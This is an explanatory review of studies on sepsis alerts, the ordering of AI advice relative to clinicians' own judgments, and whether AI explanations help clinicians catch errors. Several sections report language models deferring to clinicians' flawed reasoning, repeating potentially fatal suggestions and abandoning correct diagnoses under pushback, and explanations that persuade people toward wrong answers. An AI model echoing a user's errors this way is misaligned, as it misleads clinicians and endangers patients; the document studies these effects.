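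Across the studies in the meta-analysis *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, patients had on average a 22% lower risk of death with electronic alerts. As with the kidney alerts, death rates that were already falling may explain part of that difference.

In interviews, 22 NHS staff described the alert as one "piece of the puzzle". They found it most useful for less experienced colleagues and on general wards, and least useful in intensive care, where senior staff already watch patients closely. This fits the idea that an alert helps only when nobody has recognised the problem. However, the study included no junior doctors, who might have had the most to say about the alert.

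### Other ways to prompt a response

Several trials tested whether prompts improve sepsis treatment. Leisman and colleagues paged the responsible clinician when part of the treatment was still missing near its deadline. They turned the pages on and off in alternate weeks instead of randomising patients. PSQH's *How to Use an Early Warning System for Sepsis* describes a trial in a Cleveland emergency department that randomised patients to usual care or to a visible sepsis flag plus a message to a pharmacist, who could speed up tests and antibiotics. Scott and colleagues randomised the order in which sites switched on a visible warning of septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* summarises their results.

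*Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and colleagues, 2026) tested giving physicians feedback after they had treated patients. When patients were discharged, a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, used their records to assess whether their care had met a US quality standard for sepsis. Experts checked its assessments and agreed with 92% of them. Half of the 66 emergency physicians in the study then got an email about each of their cases, and sometimes a phone call from the head of the sepsis programme. The others got feedback months later, and only on the few cases that the hospital reported to the government.

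| Prompt | Measure of treatment | With the prompt | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder page (Leisman and colleagues) | All recommended treatment given on time | 22.7% | 17.1% |
| Flag plus pharmacist (PSQH) | Time from arrival to antibiotics | 2.3 hours | 3.0 hours |
| Septic shock warning (Scott and colleagues) | Early sepsis treatment | 39.0% | 38.9% |
| Feedback emails (Boussina and colleagues) | Care met the quality standard | 82.9% | 70.1% |

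The prompts that worked gave a specific person a specific task. The page alerted the responsible clinician that something was missing, and the pharmacist could follow up on an antibiotic that a busy doctor had forgotten. The warning that only reported a risk changed nothing. Having a specific task may explain the difference, which would fit the wider evidence on getting advice to the right person, but the four studies can't prove it because they differed in many other ways.

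Improvements in treatment haven't clearly led to fewer deaths. In the study by Leisman and colleagues, 8.4% of patients died with the reminder pages and 8.3% without them. In the first 28 days, the Cleveland patients with the flag spent more days alive and out of hospital (24.1 compared with 22.5), but Hospital Healthcare reports no significant difference in hospital deaths. These studies were probably too small to detect a modest effect on mortality.

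The standards may also be part of the problem. Boussina and colleagues cite a review that found no strong evidence that meeting the US quality standard improves survival. Most of the gain in their trial came from a rule about giving a large volume of fluid, which doctors can also satisfy by documenting a good reason to give less. Some doctors may have learned to write better notes without changing how they treated patients.

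Sepsis is also hard to diagnose correctly. In Leisman and colleagues' study, clinicians stopped antibiotics within 48 hours for about a third of the patients, and about 69% had no positive culture. A negative culture doesn't rule out sepsis, but many of these patients may never have had it, even though a clinician had agreed that it was likely. A reminder to finish the treatment makes such patients more likely to get the full course of tests, antibiotics and fluids.

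### Who should get the alert?

The SEPTIC trial, led by Columbia University, was designed to test whether sepsis alerts should go to nurses, to the clinicians who prescribe treatment, to both or to nobody. Each patient who met simple criteria for inflammation was randomly assigned to one of these four groups. If the patient's group called for an alert, it popped up when the nurse or prescriber opened the chart. The trial left out patients already being treated for sepsis, which removes many of the redundant alerts that clinicians complain about. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients* lists an enrolment of 25,668 for the emergency department part, and the companion entry for inpatients lists another 12,284.

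This factorial design can show whether two alerts work better than one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average time to treatment is 180 minutes with no alert, 165 with a nurse alert, 160 with a prescriber alert and 158 with both. The nurse alert saves 15 minutes by itself but only 2 when the prescriber also gets one. A hospital with these results could spare its nurses the interruption with little delay to treatment. If the time with both alerts were 130 minutes instead, the two together would save more time than the sum of their separate savings, perhaps because nurses and doctors can discuss the patient more easily when they have seen the same warning.

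The trial mainly measures how quickly patients get treatment, so it may not show whether alerts save lives. The same staff treated patients in all four groups, so an alert about one patient could make them more watchful with the next, which would make the alerts look less effective than they are. According to BiotechHunter's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients*, the emergency department part finished in July 2024. As of early December 2026, the researchers had published the protocol but apparently no results.

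## Should clinicians see AI advice before or after forming their own view?

A sepsis alert may arrive before or after a doctor begins to suspect sepsis, and the hospital can't control which. The hospital has more control when AI reads a scan or suggests a diagnosis, because the software can show its answer at once or hold it back until the clinician has recorded their own.

The order matters because of anchoring, the tendency of a first answer to influence later judgment. An early answer can affect how carefully a clinician looks as well as what they conclude. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study of radiologists. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, and they inspected the images less closely. But a clinician's own first answer can also anchor them, making it easy to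 dismiss good advice.

There are four practical options:

| Workflow | What happens | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first | The clinician reads the AI's answer, then works through the case | The clinician adopts the AI's mistake |
| Advice alongside the case | The case and the AI's answer appear together | The same, though the clinician can choose to study the case first |
| Human-first | The clinician records an answer, then sees the AI's | The clinician keeps their own mistake |
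| Disagreement only | The clinician records an answer, and the AI's appears only if it differs | The clinician takes silence as confirmation of a shared mistake |

Researchers often treat the first two as one workflow, because in both the clinician has the advice before answering. Radiologists call advice alongside the case "concurrent reading" and the human-first workflow "second reading".

### Physicians who thought aloud

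*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* (Yin, Ngiam and colleagues, *Management Science*, 2025) provides the clearest result in favour of clinicians forming their own view first. Physicians diagnosed cases while thinking aloud. Some received no AI advice, some received advice together with the clinical information, and some received it after making an initial diagnosis. Accuracy and calibration were best when the advice came after the initial diagnosis and worst with no advice.

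The recordings suggest why. Physicians who had to diagnose first processed the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasoning. They were better at telling correct advice from incorrect, and they gained more from good advice that contradicted their first diagnosis.

However, thinking aloud may itself make people reason more carefully. All the physicians did it, so the comparison is fair, but a doctor who types a quick first diagnosis in silence may not get the same benefit.

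### A trial with 70 physicians

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) found a different result. They gave 39 residents and 31 senior physicians an hour to solve up to six written cases. The AI, GPT-4 with custom instructions, listed five possible diagnoses and seven next steps. It could also produce a table that compared its suggestions with the physician's and criticised each one.

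In the AI-first group, physicians pasted the case into the system and saw its analysis before answering. In the human-first group, physicians answered using ordinary resources such as Google and PubMed, then pasted the case and their answers into the system. They could revise their answers after reading the AI's response.

| | AI-first | Human-first |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 27 | 43 |
| Completed cases | 108 | 146 |
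| Average score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

The human-first physicians averaged 75% on their first answers, which they gave using conventional resources alone. Their gain of about 7 points after using AI includes any benefit from looking at the case a second time, which can't be separated out because no group reviewed a case twice without AI. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, not significantly different from either group.

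The overall difference between the two orders was 3.0 percentage points in favour of AI-first, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −1.7 to 7.6. The trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points, so it can't rule out a modest advantage for AI-first.

AI-first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). These answers are the most likely to affect a patient's care, but they made up only 4 of the 19 points in the score, so the advantage was about a third of a point per case. The other 15 points were for listing plausible diagnoses and giving evidence for and against them.

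The human-first physicians also improved on those four points after seeing the AI's response. Their scores rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, or about 8% of all cases. The researchers couldn't count such changes among the AI-first physicians, who hadn't recorded answers before seeing the AI's response.

An earlier trial with the same cases found no significant benefit from ordinary GPT-4, and Everett and colleagues credit the custom instructions for the improvement. They may be right, but physicians' experience with AI may also have contributed, since 32% of those in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the new one.

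### The second opinion that wasn't independent

The human-first group had another disadvantage, because GPT-4 received the physician's answers along with the case. Although it was instructed to analyse the case independently, its answers moved towards the physician's. In a random sample of 58 cases, half from each group, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared on the AI's list in 48% of the human-first cases and 3% of the AI-first cases. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

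The sample was small, and the researchers made this comparison after the trial. The physician may also have been right, so an overlap isn't necessarily a mistake. But a physician who sees all three of their diagnoses on the AI's list will probably take it as confirmation, even though the model may only be repeating what they typed.

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) followed this up with simulations. They gave 61 difficult published cases to 21 versions of eight models, first alone and then with a clinician's reasoning attached. In one condition, the clinician's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one. In another, the list omitted it, and the suggested next steps were ones an inexperienced doctor might propose.

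When models received a clinician's list that lacked the correct diagnosis, they were on average 5.4 percentage points less likely to list it themselves than when they worked alone. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 with its extra reasoning switched off listed the correct diagnosis 75.5% of the time when working alone and 65.1% after receiving the flawed list. Out of 100 patients whose doctor had missed the diagnosis, the model would therefore fail to suggest it for about 10 more if it saw the doctor's list first.

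When the clinician's list included the correct diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 points more often. Much of this apparent benefit may be repetition of the clinician's list, and the clinician already had the diagnosis.

The models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the next steps that expert raters had judged potentially fatal. Gemini 3 Pro, at its highest reasoning setting, repeated 11.1%.

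A model that keeps its correct answers when a clinician disagrees may also keep its wrong ones. When the researchers argued for a plausible but wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o gave up a correct one 97% of the time, while GPT-5 with extra reasoning did so only about 6% of the time. But when the models were wrong and the researchers argued for the correct diagnosis, GPT-4o always changed its answer, while GPT-5 did so only about 27% of the time. Newer models have since replaced these, so a hospital would need to repeat the test on the model it plans to use.

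One remedy was to add a sentence to the input saying that the clinician wasn't confident in their reasoning. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, this recovered the correct diagnoses lost to the flawed list, without reducing the benefit of a good one. Lopez and colleagues also recommend that clinicians get the model's list before entering any of their own reasoning, at least for models that conform easily.

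The software can produce its answer from the chart alone, store it, and reveal it after the clinician has answered. This keeps either opinion from anchoring the other. If the clinician then discusses the case with the model, its original answer is still available for comparison.

### Reading order in radiology

Image-reading AI usually analyses the scan without using the radiologist's opinion. Radiology studies can therefore show how seeing AI advice before or after forming a view affects clinicians, without the complication of a model that copies the clinician's view.

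In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers alongside each image, while the other eight recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's. The AI gave a confidence score for each finding and flagged those at 60% or more.

When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists reported it 71% of the time if they saw the advice from the start and 65% of the time if they answered first. The difference was largest for findings that didn't need urgent care (76% against 65%). It was very small for critical findings (67% against 65%), perhaps because the radiologists took more care over them.

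On the findings where the correct answer was least disputed, accuracy depended on whether the AI was right:

| | Advice alongside | Human-first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

By the formula for final accuracy, showing the advice alongside rather than afterward gains 2 points when the AI is right and loses 4 when it is wrong, so the two orders tie when the AI is right two-thirds of the time. This AI was right about 94% of the time across all findings, which is consistent with the slightly higher overall accuracy when advice was shown alongside (91% against 90%). With so few radiologists, any of these small differences could be due to chance.

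Participants who answered before seeing the AI's advice kept their own views mainly by ignoring it, so they gained little from the second opinion. They revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those where they disagreed with the AI. Keeping their answer was usually a mistake, because the AI was right in roughly two-thirds of the disagreements. This follows from its accuracy of 94%, their accuracy of 90%, and their agreement with it on 89% of findings.

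Other radiologists have been much easier to sway. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which Pesapane and colleagues secretly altered 30% of the AI's outputs. Radiologists who saw the AI's advice first followed it when it was wrong in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). Reading the images first gave them almost no protection, since they still switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%).

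In *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) tested 12 radiologists on knee scans and 44 readers of varying expertise on ECGs, which record the heart's electrical activity. AI-first workflows were more accurate than human-first ones, and more accurate than either the humans or the AI alone.

A second reading with software can still find disease that a radiologist has missed. In *Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)*, experienced readers looked for polyps on CT scans of the bowel, then checked again with detection software. Their sensitivity rose from 57.5% to 64.4%, and their specificity fell from 91.0% to 89.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. The study compared this method with unaided reading, so it doesn't show whether seeing the software's marks from the start would have worked as well.

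### Why the studies disagree

The better order depends partly on how accurate the AI is. As with the hypothetical displays X and Y, a workflow that makes clinicians follow the AI does better when the AI is usually right. GPT-4 alone scored 12 points higher than the physicians in Everett's study did without it, which favours showing the AI's advice first.

The task matters too. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested a language model called PULSE on 82 difficult cases of hormonal disease. Five junior specialists diagnosed the cases before reviewing the AI's output, while three other junior specialists and three residents had the output from the start. Accuracy was similar among the specialists. Those who diagnosed before seeing the output gave the right diagnosis as their first choice in 48% to 56%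 of cases, compared with 45% to 60% for those who had it from the start.

But the effect on agreement was the reverse of what Fogliato and colleagues found. The human-first specialists tended to be right and wrong on the same cases as the AI, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.88 (1 is a perfect match). When the advice was shown alongside the case, the correlations were 0.29 to 0.60 for specialists and 0.39 to 0.75 for residents. The groups were tiny and contained different people, so individual habits could explain some of the difference.

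The kind of advice could explain more. A veterinary radiologist who disagreed with a flag had to go back to an image they had already judged, and the only support for the flag was a percentage. The specialists in Huang's study got a written diagnosis backed by medical literature, for rare diseases they often hadn't recognised. Junior specialists were right only 35% of the time without AI, so they had good reason to reconsider. After seeing the AI's output, they corrected 35% to 47% of their wrong diagnoses.

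Clinicians who first reach a correct answer can also be persuaded to abandon it, especially when the wrong advice appears well sourced. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared the answers of 46 physicians with and without a language model. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model, and helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one. But physicians resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when it had no supporting citation and only 35% when it had one.

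Which order looks better can also depend on the outcome measured. Everett's trial shows no clear difference in total score but an AI-first advantage in final decisions. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which order made no difference to final accuracy, though seeing the AI's advice first tended to make people defer to it more.

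In Everett's study, the human-first physicians got a less independent second opinion than the AI-first group because the AI had their input when it produced its analysis. In 10% of their cases, the AI also left out the table comparing their ideas with its own. The AI-first advantage may therefore come partly from better advice rather than from seeing it earlier. A trial could separate the two effects by adding a third group that answers first and then sees an AI analysis produced without its input.

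### Showing advice only when it differs

Fogliato's figures give a rough idea of how a disagreement-only display might perform. The radiologists who formed their own view first initially disagreed with the AI on about 12% of findings, or nearly four per X-ray. If the AI is right in two-thirds of disagreements, the display would be right far more often than most drug alerts are. But nearly four interruptions per image is a lot, and these radiologists dismissed the AI's advice in nearly all of these disagreements. A hospital could limit the display to critical findings, or to disagreements where the AI is confident.

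The display would also miss errors that the radiologist and the AI both make. The radiologists were wrong on about 10% of findings, and by the same arithmetic the AI was also wrong on about a quarter of those. The display would show nothing in those cases, which would falsely reassure the radiologists. Xu and colleagues suggest a milder version, in which clinicians always get a short rationale and see more evidence when their first diagnosis differs from the AI's.

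### Time, and the token first answer

Asking clinicians for their own answer first may take longer. In Everett's trial, the human-first group took 57 seconds more per case, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap grew to 92 seconds when the researchers left out six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions. For a doctor with 20 such cases a day, these differences would add 19 to 31 minutes. The veterinary radiologists took just over three minutes per image in either order. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, cites several studies in which concurrent reading was faster than second reading but performance was minimally worse.

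Showing advice alongside the case can also add time. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, AI advice during the visit lengthened the average consultation from 329 to 364 seconds.

A bigger risk is that busy clinicians will enter anything to get the AI's answer. The six physicians who broke the rules in Everett's trial were all in the human-first group, and their lapses included pasting in the case without their own answers. They had volunteered for a paid, supervised session, so compliance on a crowded ward could be much worse. Clinicians who enter a token answer lose the benefit of thinking first, and if the software passes that answer to a language model, it may also skew the model's advice.

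The veterinary study suggests this isn't inevitable. Every finding was set to "no" by default, so participants could have gone straight to the AI's answers without entering anything. They evidently didn't, because they ended up detecting 83% of the findings that were present and changed very few answers after seeing the AI's.

Clinicians are more likely to give an honest first answer if doing so is quick. The software could ask for one leading diagnosis and how sure the clinician is, and only when a mistake would be serious. It should keep the first answer even if the clinician changes it, so that the hospital can count how often the AI's advice corrected a wrong answer and how often it led a clinician to abandon a right one. If first answers take two seconds or become less accurate over the months, clinicians are probably entering them without much thought.

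Trainees need practice in reasoning, so forming their own view before seeing AI advice may be worth some extra time even if it doesn't improve today's diagnosis. *When AI Becomes the First Consultant* argues that learners should form and test their own hypotheses before consulting AI, but says the expected benefits still need testing. In an emergency, it would be hard to justify holding back a warning until a doctor has typed an opinion, whatever the doctor's experience.

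## Do explanations help clinicians catch the AI's mistakes?

If an AI gives only a diagnosis, a clinician who disagrees has no reasoning to check. Developers therefore add explanations, which the FDA also encourages through its condition that clinicians be able to review the basis for a recommendation. A good explanation would expose a wrong answer, but an explanation can also make any answer more convincing, whether it is right or wrong.

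### What can accompany an answer

| Addition | What a clinician can check | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence figure | Whether this answer is one of the system's less certain ones | Why it is uncertain, or whether the figure is calibrated |
| Heat map | Whether the model relied on the diseased area or on something irrelevant | What the model made of that area |
| Similar past images | Whether the patient's image really resembles the examples | Whether equally similar images had a different diagnosis |
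| List of alternatives | Whether the clinician has overlooked a possibility | Whether the right diagnosis is missing from the list |
| Written reasoning | Whether the stated findings are present and point to this disease | Whether those findings actually produced the answer |

The review *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found 26 papers that used explanations in AI for skin cancer. Image-based explanations were the most common kind, and the most common image-based technique was Grad-CAM, which produces heat maps that colour the parts of an image that contributed most to the prediction. According to the 2026 review *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, Grad-CAM may highlight a broad region instead of a precise structure. Even with a perfect heat map of a mole, a doctor couldn't tell from the map whether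 the model had misread the mole's border.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) includes a case in which GPT-4's list of diagnoses and its written reasoning differed. A 59-year-old woman had been blind in one eye for years when the eye became inflamed. Scans showed a mass in the eye and more in her liver, caused by a melanoma that began in the eye. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for a list, none of its five possibilities was melanoma. Its answer was a melanoma that had spread from the eye when they asked it to explain step by step, and the explanation included the point that years of blindness fitted a long-standing eye disease.

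A doctor can check that reasoning against the patient's history. But the same explanation included a point headed "Pathological Confirmation", although the case gave no lab result and mentioned only that surgeons had removed the eye, partly to obtain tissue. A hurried reader might miss this and take the diagnosis as proven.

### Heat maps that showed the mistake

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* an early test of whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. Clinicians in 13 US states read nine written cases of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. The Hospitalist reports that the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 to see predictions alone. Some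 predictions came from a standard model and others from a systematically biased one.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the other results:

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased AI | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model cost the clinicians about 11 points. The explanations recovered about 2 of these, a difference that could be due to chance.

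This is discouraging because the explanations contained the clue clinicians needed. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Low bone density is a sign of age, and a clinician who saw it highlighted had good reason to distrust the prediction. But two-thirds of participants didn't know AI could be biased by patients' demographics, so many may not have understood what the highlighting meant.

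Explanations may work better when they use the features that specialists look for. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had a mean balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 79.9% with AI alone and 82.7% with explanations designed to resemble a dermatologist's. The gain was statistically significant, but 20 dermatologists did worse with explanations, while 34 did better and 22 did the same. An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that such explanations raised dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the system, but that trust is useful only if it rises more when the AI is right than when it is wrong.

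### One prediction, four displays

The dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues, mentioned earlier for its finding on order, compared four formats directly. The final version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Its main figures match those in the 2025 preprint, which gives more detail.

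The researchers recruited 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years' experience. Each physician saw 12 photographs of skin conditions and could name up to three diagnoses per photograph. An image-reading model supplied its own diagnosis. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of four displays: only the prediction and a confidence figure, a heat map, three similar images, or a written explanation. They also randomised whether physicians answered before or after seeing the AI's output.

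The similar images all showed the condition the model had predicted. If the model mistook Lyme disease for eczema, the physician would see three pictures of eczema and none of Lyme disease.

A different model, GPT-4V, wrote the written explanations. The researchers gave it the photograph and the first model's diagnosis, and instructed it to list only reasons for that diagnosis, in short bullet points. The explanations therefore didn't describe how the first model had reached its answer, and they supported wrong diagnoses as well as right ones. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have made the explanations sound more confident.

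Without AI, physicians put the right diagnosis first in 11.5% of cases and included it among their three in 16.1%. With AI, these figures rose by 21.5 and 43.5 percentage points. The gains with each display were:

| Display | Right diagnosis first | Right diagnosis among three |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +25.8 points | +45.0 points |
| Heat map | +21.6 points | +48.8 points |
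| Similar images | +21.0 points | +43.8 points |
| Written explanation | +17.7 points | +36.9 points |

*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news article by Zewe, reports that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. That is true of the first column, but the differences could easily be due to chance. Clinicians did 8.1 points better with the prediction alone than with the written explanation, with a 95% confidence interval from 20.7 points better to 4.4 points worse. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same two gains from the journal version and correctly notes that the difference isn't significant. The safest reading is that explanations did not clearly improve accuracy, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect either way.

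Written explanations did have one apparent benefit. Physicians' confidence was more closely correlated with their accuracy when they had written explanations (0.49) than when they worked without AI (0.08). A doctor whose confidence tracks their accuracy has a better idea of when to ask a colleague or order a biopsy. The finding needs to be replicated, because the reported p-value suggests that the higher correlation is based on only about 26 physicians.

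### Did the physicians really resist bad advice?

When the AI was wrong, physicians' accuracy changed by no more than about 2 points, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians were resilient to its mistakes. They think experts check an explanation against what they already know, while laypeople use it to form an opinion.

The data support this less well than they seem to. Physicians were right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so wrong advice could turn few correct answers into wrong ones. In 100 cases of about average difficulty where the AI is wrong, physicians working alone would get about 88 wrong anyway. If they replaced all 88 answers with the AI's wrong answers, their accuracy wouldn't change. A better test would count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis, whatever they had thought before.

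The physicians also resisted good advice. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI would be right about 79% of the time, yet physicians using it put the right diagnosis first in only about 33% of cases. So when the AI was right, they put its diagnosis first at most about 42% of the time, though they often listed it second or third. Some of what looks like resistance to errors may therefore be general reluctance to let the AI change their first choice.

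The 79% was also much better than the model's usual performance. On the full test set, it correctly identified an average of 48% of cases across the four main diseases in the study. The experiment shows how physicians use a fairly good AI, but they might have learned to treat this model differently in practice.

Xu and colleagues measured deference by labelling participants "deferential" if they were right only on cases the AI got right. This works poorly for a task this hard. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each photograph would get both of any two given photographs wrong 78% of the time. If the AI also got those two wrong, the researchers would probably label that physician deferential. Some of the participants' details also look unreliable, since the preprint's tables of physicians include an under-18 age group.

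That caution also applies to the comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task. They were more likely than physicians to be deferential, by 6.7 points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). Among physicians, seeing the AI's output first increased deference most when the output included written explanations (19 points). This extra deference may have left final accuracy unchanged partly because the physicians who saw the AI's output first reviewed each case again with it hidden.

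### How written explanations swayed lay people

A separate experiment with 623 lay people shows the effect of persuasion more clearly. They judged whether photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. With only two options, anyone who switched to a wrong answer had to give up a correct one. Participants were right 69.7% of the time without AI, so there were many correct answers that wrong advice could change. The AI was right on exactly 10 of each person's 12 photographs.

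| Display | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Displays that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. This pattern would be expected if the explanations made people follow the AI more without helping them judge its answers. The extra loss from written explanations could by itself be due to chance, but the wider gap between results with right and wrong advice was statistically significant (p = 0.03).

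The quality of the explanations, which three dermatologists had rated for correctness and usefulness, mattered surprisingly little. When the AI was right, poorly rated written explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 11 points more than poorly rated heat maps did.

In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma. In its written explanation, the AI cited the mole's asymmetry, a well-known warning sign of melanoma that harmless moles can also have. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely invented signs. More often it cited signs that were only partly present or hard to see. Looking at the photograph again might not expose the mistake, because the description could be accurate. The reader would also need to know how often harmless moles look like that.

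Yet the written explanations produced the largest average gain, 7.7 points, compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone. Relative to the prediction alone, they added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. By the earlier formula, the two displays give equal average results when the AI is right about 58% of the time. Above that rate, the explanations give better average results because they are more persuasive, even if nobody gets better at catching errors.

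### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

The most favourable evidence for written reasoning comes from Spitzer and colleagues. They asked 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' experience to type a diagnosis for each of 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI scans. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short comment on each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

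| | Plain answer | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| AI's diagnosis was right (top answer for the list) | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Radiologists followed a right diagnosis | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Radiologists rejected a wrong diagnosis | 69–75% | 20–37% | 70% |

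(The ranges cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations. With step-by-step reasoning, every wrong diagnosis came with an incorrect explanation.)

Only step-by-step reasoning clearly improved on having no AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2 points). But the instructions for each format also changed GPT-4's diagnoses. It was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave a plain answer. When it gave a list, its first diagnosis was right in 13. So radiologists who saw the reasoning received more accurate advice as well as more explanation.

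If every radiologist in a group goes from wrong to right on one case, the group's accuracy rises by 5 points. As a rough estimate, one extra correct answer could therefore account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points by which reasoning beat the plain answer. Three extra correct answers could account for all of reasoning's 9.7-point lead over the list. However, the right diagnosis was second on the list in three further cases, where radiologists could have chosen it.

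The researchers tried to separate the effect of the format from that of the advice's quality. In a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the odds of a right answer were still about 1.7 times as high with reasoning as with the plain answer. The researchers also looked only at cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or equally wrong in all three formats. In those cases, radiologists scored 94% with reasoning, 96% with the list, 90% with the plain answer and 78% without AI, and reasoning had no significant advantage. This second comparison is fairer, but the high scores suggest that GPT-4 was right in nearly all of those cases, so we can't tell from them whether reasoning helps when GPT-4 is wrong.

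The figures for rejecting wrong advice are more direct evidence, and they don't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning helped radiologists identify errors. When the AI gave its reasoning, radiologists rejected 70% of wrong diagnoses, about the same as when it gave a plain answer. Radiologists did better with reasoning mainly because they followed more of the correct diagnoses. They followed 94% of correct diagnoses even when the explanation was wrong, so the explanations are unlikely to have helped by letting them verify each step.

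When the list's top answer was wrong, radiologists went along with it in 63% to 80% of cases, even though a list of alternatives is supposed to keep doctors from settling on one diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. That is plausible, and the case of the woman with melanoma shows how it could happen. But the AI was wrong on different cases in each format, and a radiologist may reach the same wrong diagnosis without help, so the size of the difference between formats is uncertain.

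Participants rated the formats about equally helpful, and their opinions alone wouldn't have revealed any of this. GPT-4 alone was also more accurate on these cases than any of the groups that used it, so radiologists' review lowered accuracy on average.

The experiment by Xu and colleagues better isolates the effect of explanations, because every display used the same model's predictions and only the explanation changed. But its written explanations were forced justifications, and many of the physicians knew too little about the diseases to judge those explanations. The radiologists, by contrast, were working in their own specialty and could compare GPT-4's reasoning with the patient's history and scans. A trial that gave specialists the same diagnoses with and without genuine reasoning could be more informative than either study.

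### When is an explanation evidence?

An explanation is evidence that an answer is right only if it would probably look worse when the answer is wrong. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a clinician finds its explanation convincing in 90% of those. The value of a convincing explanation then depends on how often the clinician also finds the explanations of wrong answers convincing:

| Wrong answers with a convincing explanation | Convincing explanations in total | Share of those where the AI is right |
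|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 72 + 18 = 90 | 80% |
| 6 of 20 | 72 + 6 = 78 | 92% |

In the top row, a convincing explanation doesn't help the clinician judge whether the AI is right, because the AI is right 80% of the time with or without it. In the bottom row, a convincing explanation rules out most of the errors. An unconvincing explanation is even more informative there, because the AI is right in only 8 of the 22 cases that have one.

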